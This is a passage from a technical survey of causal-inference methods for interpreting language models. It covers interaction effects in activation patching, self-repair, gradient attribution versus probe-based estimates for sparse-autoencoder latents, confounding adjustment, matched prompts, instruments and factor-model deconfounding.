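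Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the corruption with new names. The table shows the effects of six of these heads, in units of logit difference. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
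| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for almost all of the loss. Corrupting L9H6, the second-strongest name mover, in a clean run even makes the right answer more likely on average, so a researcher who had only the noising result would conclude that the head is harmful.

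Ranking by NIE therefore undervalues heads whose function other heads can take over. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4 and 12 by PIE but between 15 and 128 by NIE. PIE, in turn, undervalues heads that work only in combination. All nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 does by PIE. These heads signal that a name is repeated, and a corrupted prompt has no repeated name for later heads to use.

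PIE also varied so much from pair to pair that its standard deviation exceeded the size of its mean for 22 of the 26 heads.

### Interaction within groups

Researchers usually use single-head scores to choose a group of heads, and then ablate the whole group or everything outside it. The single scores don't determine the result. For two components $A$ and $B$, corrupted together in a clean run, the joint effect is

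$$\mathrm{NIE}(A,B) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B),$$

where xINT, the cross-interaction, is whatever the single effects leave unexplained. Larger groups have one such term for every subset of two or more components. For a circuit of 26 heads, that is about 67 million terms.

The indirect-object circuit shows how large the cross-interaction can be. Ablating all 144 heads, by setting them to their corrupted activations, lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75, so the model did better with every head ablated than with only the circuit ablated. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

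The other 118 heads explain this. With the circuit intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model. With the circuit ablated, ablating them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so they are pushing the output towards the wrong name. The difference between these two effects, −2.52, is the cross-interaction between the two groups. A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much performance remains. That test gives only the 1.44 and would miss the reversal.

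The sign of a cross-interaction shows how two components are related. If one head supplies information to another, ablating either has less effect once the other is ablated, and xINT is negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repetition. xINT is positive when two components do overlapping work, because ablating either then has more effect once the other is ablated. On the greater-than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

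### Redundant causes

Philosophers have long known that removing one cause at a time can miss causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken with only one of them, so neither counts as a cause if a cause must be something without which the bottle would not have broken. This is called overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it.

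In a network with preemption, a researcher can search for further causes by ablating the known components and seeing which others start to matter. With overdetermination, no single ablation has much effect, so there may be no known component to start from. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into inactive components. This works in the saturating example above, where noising gives each contribution only 0.117 but denoising gives each 0.865. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each remains detectable.

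There is better evidence for preemption. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why scores from the intact model can't detect it. Suppose $Y = A + (1 - A)B$, with $A = B = 1$ on every prompt, and add a third component $N$, also equal to 1, that doesn't affect the output. Ablating either $B$ or $N$ alone leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient with respect to each is zero. But once $A$ is ablated, ablating $B$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating $N$ still has no effect. No score based on the activations, gradients and single ablations of the intact model can distinguish $B$ from $N$.

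Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the known heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This increase includes interactions of every order between the head and the removed group, so the method doesn't need to test every subset. When the removed group was the three name movers of GPT-2 small, the method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed on the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much the removal damages the model.

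The comparison somewhat favours their method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backup heads by their effect after ablating the same three name movers. The method also requires knowing which group to remove, so it addresses preemption but not overdetermination.

### How much self-repair is real

In self-repair, later components offset part of the damage from an ablation. McGrath and colleagues studied this in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, with the total effect of ablating it, which includes the responses of later layers. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

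Two responses accounted for this. A later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which was named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, although dropout had been an earlier hypothesis for the cause.

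McGrath and colleagues also gave a toy model for each response. In each, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always zero and ablating $x$ can't change it. Under true self-repair, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is ablated.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent self-repair is partial erasure that was there all along. A 30% income tax works the same way. If a person's income falls by 100, take-home pay falls by only 70 because the tax falls by 30, not because anyone has replaced the lost income.

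A single ablation can't separate a backup that switches on from an opposing component that responds in proportion, so they varied the size of the disturbance. Four language models had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core to a series of values labelled by a dose $\lambda$, where $+1$ is its clean value, $-1$ is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later neuron or direction $r$ contributed to the correct verdict:

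$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

The measured responses were close to straight lines between $-1$ and $+1$, whereas a backup that switches on would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these slopes, 52 were negative, so those directions contributed more as the core's signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core, seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers also had close to straight-line responses, all with negative slopes. L10H7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope.

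This is good evidence that much of the response is gradual and already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that the response is always a release of opposition. Ahmad and colleagues note that the doses they held out to test the lines lay inside the fitted range, so other smooth curves might fit as well. A negative slope can also mean either that a head does less harm or that it gives more help. Ahmad and colleagues count the backup head L10H2 as a counterweight, their term for any component with a negative slope. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues, using a different corruption, found that L10H2's noising effect was already positive in the intact model (+0.05) and rose to +0.31 once they ablated the name movers.

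*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divides the repair in GPT-2 XL into its parts. After the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name were ablated, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Heads known to suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. All other heads and MLP layers accounted for another 0.51, and the final rescaling of the residual stream accounted for most of the small remainder. The 0.51 is a net figure for hundreds of components and may include unidentified ones that also suppress the name, so reduced suppression explains at least a third of the repair and possibly much more.

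Freezing the responding heads at their normal outputs doesn't show whether they are counterweights either. When Gong and colleagues did this after removing the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. But freezing a counterweight would also lower the preference, because the head would keep opposing the right name as strongly as it normally does.

Self-repair may also matter less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models that had each lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12 logits. They saw a similar trend in a second model family, but only on the indirect-object task.

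A component that cancels a fixed share of another's effect does not cause any interaction. In the tax example, gaining 100 and losing 100 both change take-home pay by 70, so NIE and PIE would agree, and both would be smaller than the direct contribution. L9H9's INT of −2.281 therefore needs a further explanation, such as a cancelling response that depends on the prompt. L10H7 suppresses a name by attending to where it appeared earlier in the text. Because the corrupted prompts contain other names, L10H7 may oppose L9H9's "Mary" in the clean run but not in the corrupted run, which would make NIE small and PIE large.

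### Removing interaction or using it

Each way of removing INT to report a component's own effect has a drawback. Ranking by PIE misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Using very similar prompts makes INT small, but it also misses heads. When the two names only trade places, even NIE leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, although L5H5 ranks second with new names. Accounting for every interaction exactly would require testing combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models.

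Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat interaction as information, as some epidemiologists do. In the indirect-object circuit, the sign of the interaction term, INT, follows the heads' roles fairly well. It is negative for the name movers and most of their backups, and positive for the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repetition.

But researchers already knew those roles from earlier experiments on groups of heads, and probably couldn't have discovered them from INT alone. INT is positive for both the induction heads and the negative name movers, even though the two groups have opposite relationships with the S-inhibition heads. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative INT, yet have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. INT is a single number that measures how a head depends on everything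 around it, so researchers can't tell from it which other heads are responsible.

INT's use as a warning is better supported, and it takes only one more patched run per component and pair of prompts because all components share the clean and corrupted runs. If NIE and PIE differ, the researcher should report both and say what the rest of the network was doing in each. If they agree, one score is enough for that component on those prompts, but the component may still interact strongly with a particular group. For example, L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, although ablating the name movers raises its noising effect by 0.26. A claim about the joint effect of a group of heads therefore requires an experiment on the whole group.

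## Confounding in activation statistics and prompt sets

Exact patching is too slow when there are very many components. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Guo and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B, for example, has 131,072 latents. Researchers therefore often rank latents by how strongly their activations are associated with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, and steer or ablate only those at the top of the list. However, the prompt can confound these associations.

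Gemma-2-9B, for example, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A feature-importance method called FDFI selected 39 latents for this task and ranked them using only their activations and the model's outputs. Setting the top latent to zero raised the probability to 0.353, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this case after seeing their overall results, using a rule that admitted only cases where latents chosen by gradient had the larger effect, so it shows that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

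### Putting association and effect on one scale

Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ the log-probability of the right answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the edit that an intervention makes. The intervention attribution is the average over prompts of the edit times the gradient:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big].$$

This product is the first-order effect of the edit, and attribution patching computes the same product for a patch. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction $d$, while zero ablation removes the latent's contribution on each prompt, so that edit varies from prompt to prompt.

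A correlation can't be compared with $\alpha$ directly, because it doesn't predict how much the output will change. Guo and colleagues get a prediction from a linear probe. The probe reads the latent's score $s = d\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation at the last position of the prompt, and fits a straight line to the output $Y$ across prompts. The slope of the line is $\beta = \mathrm{cov}(s,Y)/\mathrm{var}(s)$. If the edit changes the score by $m$ on average, the probe-implied change is

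$$\rho(\Delta) = m\,\beta .$$

If $\beta$ were a causal effect, $\rho$ and $\alpha$ would agree for small edits.

### Directions that ordinary prompts never vary

Observed activations and outputs don't generally determine $\alpha$, however cleverly a researcher analyses them. The proof is short. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the activations on the observed prompts, and let $w$ be a direction perpendicular to all the differences $x_i - x_1$. For any number $t$, define a rival to the true output function:

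$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,w\cdot(x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F_t$ and $F$ give the same outputs there, and therefore the same correlations, significance tests and probe coefficients. But the gradient of $F_t$ is $\nabla F + t\,w$, so the attribution for steering by $\varepsilon w$ is $\varepsilon t\,\|w\|^2$ higher under $F_t$ than under $F$. Since $t$ can be any number, so can the effect of steering.

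Suppose two prompts have activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and outputs 0 and 1. The output function could be $x_1$, $x_1 + 5x_2$ or $x_1 - 5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ now stand for the two activation coordinates. All three fit the data perfectly, but they predict that raising $x_2$ by 1 changes the output by 0, 5 and −5 respectively.

Guo and colleagues checked how much of a typical edit lies in such directions. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in a group. Activations from eleven prompts span at most ten dimensions, while GPT-2 small, the smallest model, has 768 dimensions at each position. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the steering edit lay outside the observed span.

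That figure is partly due to the small size of the groups, and more prompts would widen the span. If natural activations filled the whole space, enough data would in principle determine the output function and its slopes. But however many prompts were added, activations would not vary in some directions, such as those at the opening words of a template that every prompt in the group shares. In any case, the researcher has the network and doesn't need to choose between candidate functions, because one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient of the true one.

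### Three sources of the gap

Once the gradients are available, the difference between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ splits exactly into three terms. Write $\gamma$ for the mean gradient and $\bar u$ for the mean edit. Write $v = \mathrm{cov}(H,s)/\mathrm{var}(s)$ for the pattern of change in all the activations that usually accompanies a rise of 1 in the score. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

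$$\alpha = \bar u\cdot\gamma + \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\bar u)\cdot(\nabla F-\gamma)\big].$$

Subtracting this from $\rho = m\beta$, and adding and subtracting $m\,v\cdot\gamma$, gives

$$\rho-\alpha = \underbrace{m(\beta - v\cdot\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(m v-\bar u)\cdot\gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\bar u)\cdot(\nabla F-\gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}} .$$

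Guo and colleagues give a small example in which each term accounts for the whole gap. The probe reads the first coordinate.

| Term | Natural activations | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two coordinates, always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −1/2 | −1 |

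The Stein residual comes from curvature. The line through $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ has slope 1, but the curve $x^3$, which passes through both points, has slope 3 at each. The residual is zero if the output function is linear plus a constant or if the activations are normally distributed.

The omitted-variable term is confounding in the usual sense. In the example, the two coordinates always move together in ordinary runs, so the first predicts the output without affecting it. The formula also applies to the made-up refusal network with $Y = 0.5H + 2U$. The head and the bypass rise together, so the pattern is $(1,1)$, while an edit to the head alone is $(1,0)$. The gradient is $(0.5, 2)$, so the term is 2, which is the difference between the association of 2.5 and the effect of 0.5.

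The edit–gradient covariance appears when the edit is largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. In the example, ablation changes nothing on prompts where the activation is already 0. Where the activation is 2, the edit is −2 and the slope is 1, so the product is −2 on those prompts and averages −1 over all prompts. Curvature also distorts the gradient estimate, as in attribution patching. Setting the activation to 0 changes the output by 0 on half the prompts and by −1 on the other half, an average of −1/2. The probe's estimate happens to be correct in this example, and the gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two.

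### How well the gradient predicts real edits

The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included capitals and birthplaces, antonyms, arithmetic and the indirect-object task. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure gradients and interventions. The table's second column covers steering with latents that FDFI selected, and the last two cover setting one such latent to zero.

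| Model | Median size of $\alpha$ relative to $\beta$ | Sign of ablation effect right, gradient / probe | Correlation with ablation effect, gradient / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 0.97 / 0.42 |

Probe coefficients were typically 20 to 35 times as large as the attributions. Random error in the coefficient could create such a gap by itself, so Guo and colleagues simulated data in which the two quantities differed only by noise. In these simulations, the median ratio of attribution to coefficient was between 7% and 23%, depending on the model, and all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed one.

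The scoring explains much of why the probe got only 17–35% of signs right, fewer than a coin toss would. A prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last position, the only one it reads. A fairer comparison from the published counts uses the 331 combinations of latent and task for which the probe-implied change and the attribution were both large enough to matter. The two had the same sign in 217 of these (66%). Even then, the probe overstated the attribution by a median factor of 7 to 11.

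Averaging the latent's activation over all positions nearly eliminated the blindness but not the overstatement, and the sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

The evidence for the gradient is strongest for small steering edits, which matter least. The attribution matched their measured effects almost perfectly and had the right sign in all 380 cases. But these edits changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1% in the median case, and the measured effect of such a small edit is practically a derivative by definition. In a harder test, each edit was as large as the latent's largest activation on any evaluation prompt. The attribution still had the right sign for at least about 95% of the FDFI latents, but it was off by more than half for 4–24% of them, depending on the model. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for 65–74%.

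Choosing the best latent for steering also became harder as the push grew. In 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient identified the latent with the strongest response every time for pushes of one standard deviation, 16 times for pushes of one maximum activation, and five times for pushes of five maximum activations. Random choice would succeed about three times. Pushes of five maximum activations changed the first word of the answer in 30–68% of runs, compared with 5–22% at one maximum activation. A researcher who wants to change the model's answer may well need a push too large for the gradient to identify the best latent reliably.

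The correlations of about 0.6 on the two Gemma models are another reason for caution. On those models, the gradient usually gets the direction of an ablation's effect right, but not how the effects differ in size. It still shortlisted latents better than correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients did. When Guo and colleagues used each score to choose a set of latents and ablated that set on held-out prompts, the gradient's set had the larger average effect in all 28 combinations. Its advantage over FDFI's own ranking was less certain, because the confidence interval included zero once they allowed for variation between tasks.

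### Adjusting for the topic of a prompt

Statisticians who can't intervene can measure the confounder and adjust for it. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) did this for toxic language in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. They argue that some topics, such as politics, attract more toxicity than others, so a unit that only responds to politics can look like a cause of toxicity.

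Inverse-propensity weighting is a standard adjustment for confounding. It weights each treated case by 1/p and each untreated case by 1/(1 − p), where p, the propensity, is the probability of treatment given the confounder. In the invented data below, a case is treated if the unit is active, and toxicity depends only on the topic.

| Topic | Unit | Prompts | Toxic answers | Weight of each prompt |
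|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Active | 80 | 24 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Politics | Inactive | 20 | 6 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Cookery | Active | 20 | 2 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Cookery | Inactive | 80 | 8 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

Without weights, 26% of answers are toxic when the unit is active and 14% when it isn't. Weights that make both topics count equally in each group bring both rates to 20%.

The method assumes that there are no other confounders. It also requires overlap, meaning that every treatment must be possible at every value of the confounder. If the unit were active on only one cookery prompt in 100, that prompt would have a weight of 100 and could almost entirely determine the result. If the unit were never active on cookery prompts, weighting could not make up for the missing cases.

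Entropy balancing avoids extreme weights by choosing all of them together. It solves

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\log w_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,g_i = 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad w_i\ge 0,$$

where $g_i$ contains the products of the treatment and the confounder on case $i$, each measured from its mean. The first constraint removes the correlation between treatment and confounder, and the objective keeps the weights as equal as possible. Fotouhi and colleagues also add a penalty that allows a small remaining imbalance. A stronger penalty moves the weights back towards equality, which means no adjustment.

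In their study the treatment is the prompt $q$, the mediator is the activation $n$ of one MLP layer, the topic is $x$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is toxic. The estimand is the change in toxicity if the model processed $q$ but the MLP had the activation it takes under another prompt $q'$. This is the noising effect with its sign reversed, but Fotouhi and colleagues never perform the swap. They estimate its result from ordinary runs. After some rearranging with Bayes' rule, each pair of prompts $i$ and $j$ contributes

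$$y_i\, w_i\left(\frac{f(n_i \mid q_j, x_i)}{f(n_i \mid q_i, x_i)} - 1\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{f(q_i)}{f(q_i\mid x_i)},$$

where $f$ is a probability density. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for topic, and the ratio compares how likely the observed activation would be under the two prompts. The average over pairs is the estimated indirect effect. To limit the influence of extreme terms, they clamp the top and bottom 5%.

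Fotouhi and colleagues applied the estimator to two language models, Bloomz (25 MLPs) and Phi-3-mini (33 MLPs). GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. After adjustment for topic, the estimated effects varied less from one MLP to another, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears when the topic is ignored.

### Problems with the topic adjustment

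The causal graph behind this result has an arrow directly from the topic to the toxicity of the answer, but a language model has access to the topic only through the prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, the topic can't change anything further, so it is a property of the treatment and not a separate cause like a patient's age, which can affect recovery whatever the treatment. The topic also doesn't confound an actual patch, because a patch sets the MLP's activation directly. Fotouhi and colleagues write that patching leaves confounding in place, but their experiments compared their estimator with a version of it that omits the topic, not with patching.

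A sensible question remains, namely which MLPs respond to whatever makes one prompt more provocative than another on the same topic. The weights are poorly suited to answering it, because overlap almost certainly fails. A prompt determines the activations while the model reads it, so an activation observed under prompt $i$ normally has no chance of occurring under prompt $j$. The ratio in the formula is then zero, and every MLP gets the same estimate whatever it does. A flat profile across layers can therefore be a symptom of failed overlap. (The unadjusted baseline has the same weakness, so this doesn't explain why the adjusted profile was the flatter one.)

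The topics make the problem worse because they were three clusters, apparently computed from the same embeddings that represent the prompts. If prompt $i$ is about politics and prompt $j$ is about cooking, the formula requires the activation that prompt $j$ would produce if it were about politics, and no such activation exists.

Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may fail, so they compress prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each so that different prompts can look alike. This restores overlap and keeps the ratio finite, but only by discarding some of the information in each prompt. Two prompts with the same 25 numbers can still differ in wording, and that difference can affect both the MLP and, by routes that bypass the MLP, the toxicity of the answer. The discarded information is then an unmeasured confounder.

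Another concern is that the activations were recorded while the model was writing its answer, so some of them may reflect toxic words it had already written.

The measured topics were also weak confounders. In Bloomz, the toxicity rates of the three clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5%. If topic were the only link between an MLP's activity and toxicity, the toxicity rate could differ between activity levels by a factor of at most $8.7/6.6 \approx 1.32$. In Phi-3-mini, the rates ranged only from 4.8% to 5.9%.

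The direct check is to ablate the MLPs each version of the estimate ranks highest and see which ablation lowers toxicity more. Fotouhi and colleagues leave this to future work. Until someone does it, the finding that toxicity is spread across many MLPs seems too uncertain to rely on.

Later research on harmful output has used other methods. *CausalDetox* (2026) adjusts for confounders that it infers from data, which raises the separate problem of unmeasured shared factors. It scores each attention head by a lower bound on the probability that the head is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, then steers or fine-tunes the selected heads. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) returns to mediation analysis and treats layers, MLPs, attention blocks and neurons as candidate mediators of harmful output.

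Adjustment is easier to justify when the question is about association, because it doesn't need to recover the effect of an intervention. For example, researchers often compare two networks by checking whether they group the same inputs together. Two similar photographs produce similar activations in almost any network, so even networks with random weights can score as alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses regression to remove the part of the score that the similarity of the inputs explains. The corrected score was better than the original at identifying networks that function alike.

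### Matched prompts

A researcher who can write the prompts can use a simpler remedy, matched pairs that differ only in the property of interest, like those used in activation patching. For toxicity, a pair could be an insulting request and a polite request to describe the same politician. Both are about politics, so the topic can't explain a difference in the model's output, and patching between them measures how much of that difference passes through a component. The researcher can also ensure overlap by writing the missing cases.

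Grouping existing prompts achieves part of this. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same answer and length. They calculated that if they had pooled all the prompts in each task, differences between groups would have made up 63–82% of the probe coefficient in the median case, so the probe would mostly have detected which answer was correct and how long the prompt was.

The grouping reduced the usable data. Only 180 to 195 groups per model had the three prompts that the main analysis required, and the antonym task had none. The grouping also didn't make the coefficient causal. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the table above remained after grouping, because prompts with the same answer and length still differ in many other ways.

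Matched pairs fail when the two prompts differ in a second property, as when every honest answer is also formal. Suppose that switching from a dishonest informal answer to an honest formal one changes a component's activation by 3. If honesty contributes $b$ and formality $c$, the pairs show only that

$$b + c = 3 .$$

To separate $b$ from $c$, the researcher needs pairs that change only formality, because more pairs of the same kind won't help. If changing formality alone changes the activation by 2 and the two effects are additive, honesty contributes the remaining 1. If the effects aren't additive, the effect of honesty may differ between formal and informal text, so the researcher needs all four combinations of honest or dishonest and formal or informal.

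Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn directions from pairs of texts without being told which properties changed. The autoencoders provably recover the properties that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the learned directions won't represent either one separately.

The problem is easy to overlook in ordinary patching experiments. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", they changed the gender associated with the word but also removed the occupation. In the indirect-object task, using new names changes who the people are and also removes the repeated name, whereas swapping the original names keeps the repetition. This helps explain why the two corruptions rank the induction heads so differently. Using new names and repeating one of them would separate the two changes.

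Some properties are hard to vary separately, though often not as hard as they seem. Harmful requests tend to contain violent words, so an attention head that responds to "kill" may look like a detector of harmful intent. The prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" helps distinguish the two because it contains the word without the harmful intent. Researchers need to suspect a particular confounder to find such prompts, so matched pairs don't protect against confounders that nobody has considered.

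### Labels as instruments

Instrumental variables are used to estimate causal effects when confounders are unmeasured. An instrument $Z$ is correlated with the supposed cause $C$, is independent of the confounder, and affects the outcome $Y$ only through $C$. Any association between $Z$ and $Y$ must then come through $C$, so in a linear model the effect of $C$ on $Y$ is $\mathrm{cov}(Z,Y)/\mathrm{cov}(Z,C)$. A common way to compute it is to regress $C$ on $Z$, then regress $Y$ on the predicted values of $C$.

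Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, apply this procedure to image classifiers that explain their answers through concepts. These classifiers predict concepts from a photograph, such as whether a bird has a green back, and then predict the species from the concepts. The photograph's lighting or background can affect both its pixels and the annotator's judgement of the concepts. In a set of 11,788 bird photographs, the image predicted the annotation better than the species did for 112 of the 312 concepts, which could be due to noise or hidden confounding.

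They use the species as the instrument. If $u$ stands for the context of the photograph, the annotation is

$$c = f(\text{species}) + h(u) + \varepsilon .$$

When the context is independent of the species, averaging the annotations for each species makes $h(u)$ a constant. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore train the classifier to predict the species averages instead of the individual annotations. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the colour of the scene led the annotator to mark the bird's back as definitely green. The species average was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier trained on the averages predicted 0.11.

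The classifier's top five guesses included the right species for 49.3% of test photographs, up from 39.5%. This increase is weaker evidence that confounding was removed than it seems, because the species averages are computed from the species labels. A classifier that learns to predict those averages therefore also learns to tell species apart.

Context and species are probably not independent either. People photograph cormorants near water and woodpeckers on trees, and averaging within a species doesn't remove a background that most of its photographs share. Averaging also discards real differences between individuals, such as the different plumage of males and females in some species.

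For the effect of a single activation, there is no need to look for an instrument, because the researcher can set the activation directly. Concepts are different. A change of wording could serve as an instrument for a concept such as honesty, but only if it affects the output through honesty alone. Suppose the new wording raises honesty by $a$ and formality by $b$, and their effects on the output are $\beta_H$ and $\beta_F$. The instrumental-variable estimate is then

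$$\frac{a\beta_H + b\beta_F}{a} = \beta_H + \frac{b}{a}\,\beta_F .$$

If honesty and formality rise by the same amount, the estimate is the sum of their effects, as it was with the unmatched pairs.

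## Inferring a shared factor from correlated activations

Matched prompts can't rule out a confounder that nobody has considered. But if the confounder is a property of the prompt that drives many components at once, their activations rise and fall together, and a researcher can use these correlations to estimate the property without knowing what it is.

Geneticists have long used this approach. People with the same ancestry share thousands of genetic variants and may also share a diet that affects their height, so a variant with no effect on height can still predict it. Geneticists therefore estimate ancestry from the correlations among variants and adjust for the estimate. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) generalized this practice into a method called the deconfounder. For neural networks, the deconfounder would be most useful where patching is impractical, such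 as when a researcher has only recordings of the activations and outputs.

### The factor model

A factor model explains the correlations among many variables by a few unmeasured variables behind them. In the linear version, the activations of $m$ components on a prompt, measured from their means, are

$$A = \Lambda Z + e .$$

Here $Z$ contains $k$ shared factors, and the $m \times k$ matrix $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, the strengths with which each factor drives each component. The vector $e$ is the variation that each component has to itself. The factors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another and with $e$, and the entries of $e$ are uncorrelated too. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

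$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^\top + D,$$

where $D$ is diagonal and contains the variances of $e$. The first term has rank at most $k$ and accounts for all the correlation between components. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), a common version of the model, also assumes that all the entries of $D$ are equal.

With one factor, the covariance of components $i$ and $j$ is $c_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$. Three components are enough to find the size of a loading, because $\lambda_1^2 = c_{12}c_{13}/c_{23}$. With a fourth component, the model also implies that $c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24}$, which a researcher can check and may find to be false.

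With two or more factors, the correlations determine them only up to rotation. For any rotation matrix $R$,

$$\Lambda Z = (\Lambda R)(R^\top Z),$$

and the rotated factors $R^\top Z$ are still uncorrelated with variance 1. Suppose the real factors are the harmfulness $h$ and the formality $f$ of a prompt. A model with the factors $(h+f)/\sqrt2$ and $(h-f)/\sqrt2$ fits the covariances equally well, although neither factor is a property that anyone would name. This doesn't matter for linear adjustment. A regression that includes both factors gives the components the same coefficients after any rotation, because each pair of factors can be computed from the other. It does matter if the researcher wants to say what the confounder is.

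### The deconfounder

Applied to a network, the method of Wang and Blei has four steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the activations alone, without using the output.
2. Check the model on held-out data. For each prompt, hide the activations of some randomly chosen components and predict them from the rest. If the check fails, choose another factor model.
3. Compute the substitute confounder for each prompt, which is the expected value of the factors given the activations, $\hat z = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid A = a]$. In the linear model with normally distributed variables, this is $\Lambda^\top\Sigma^{-1}a$.
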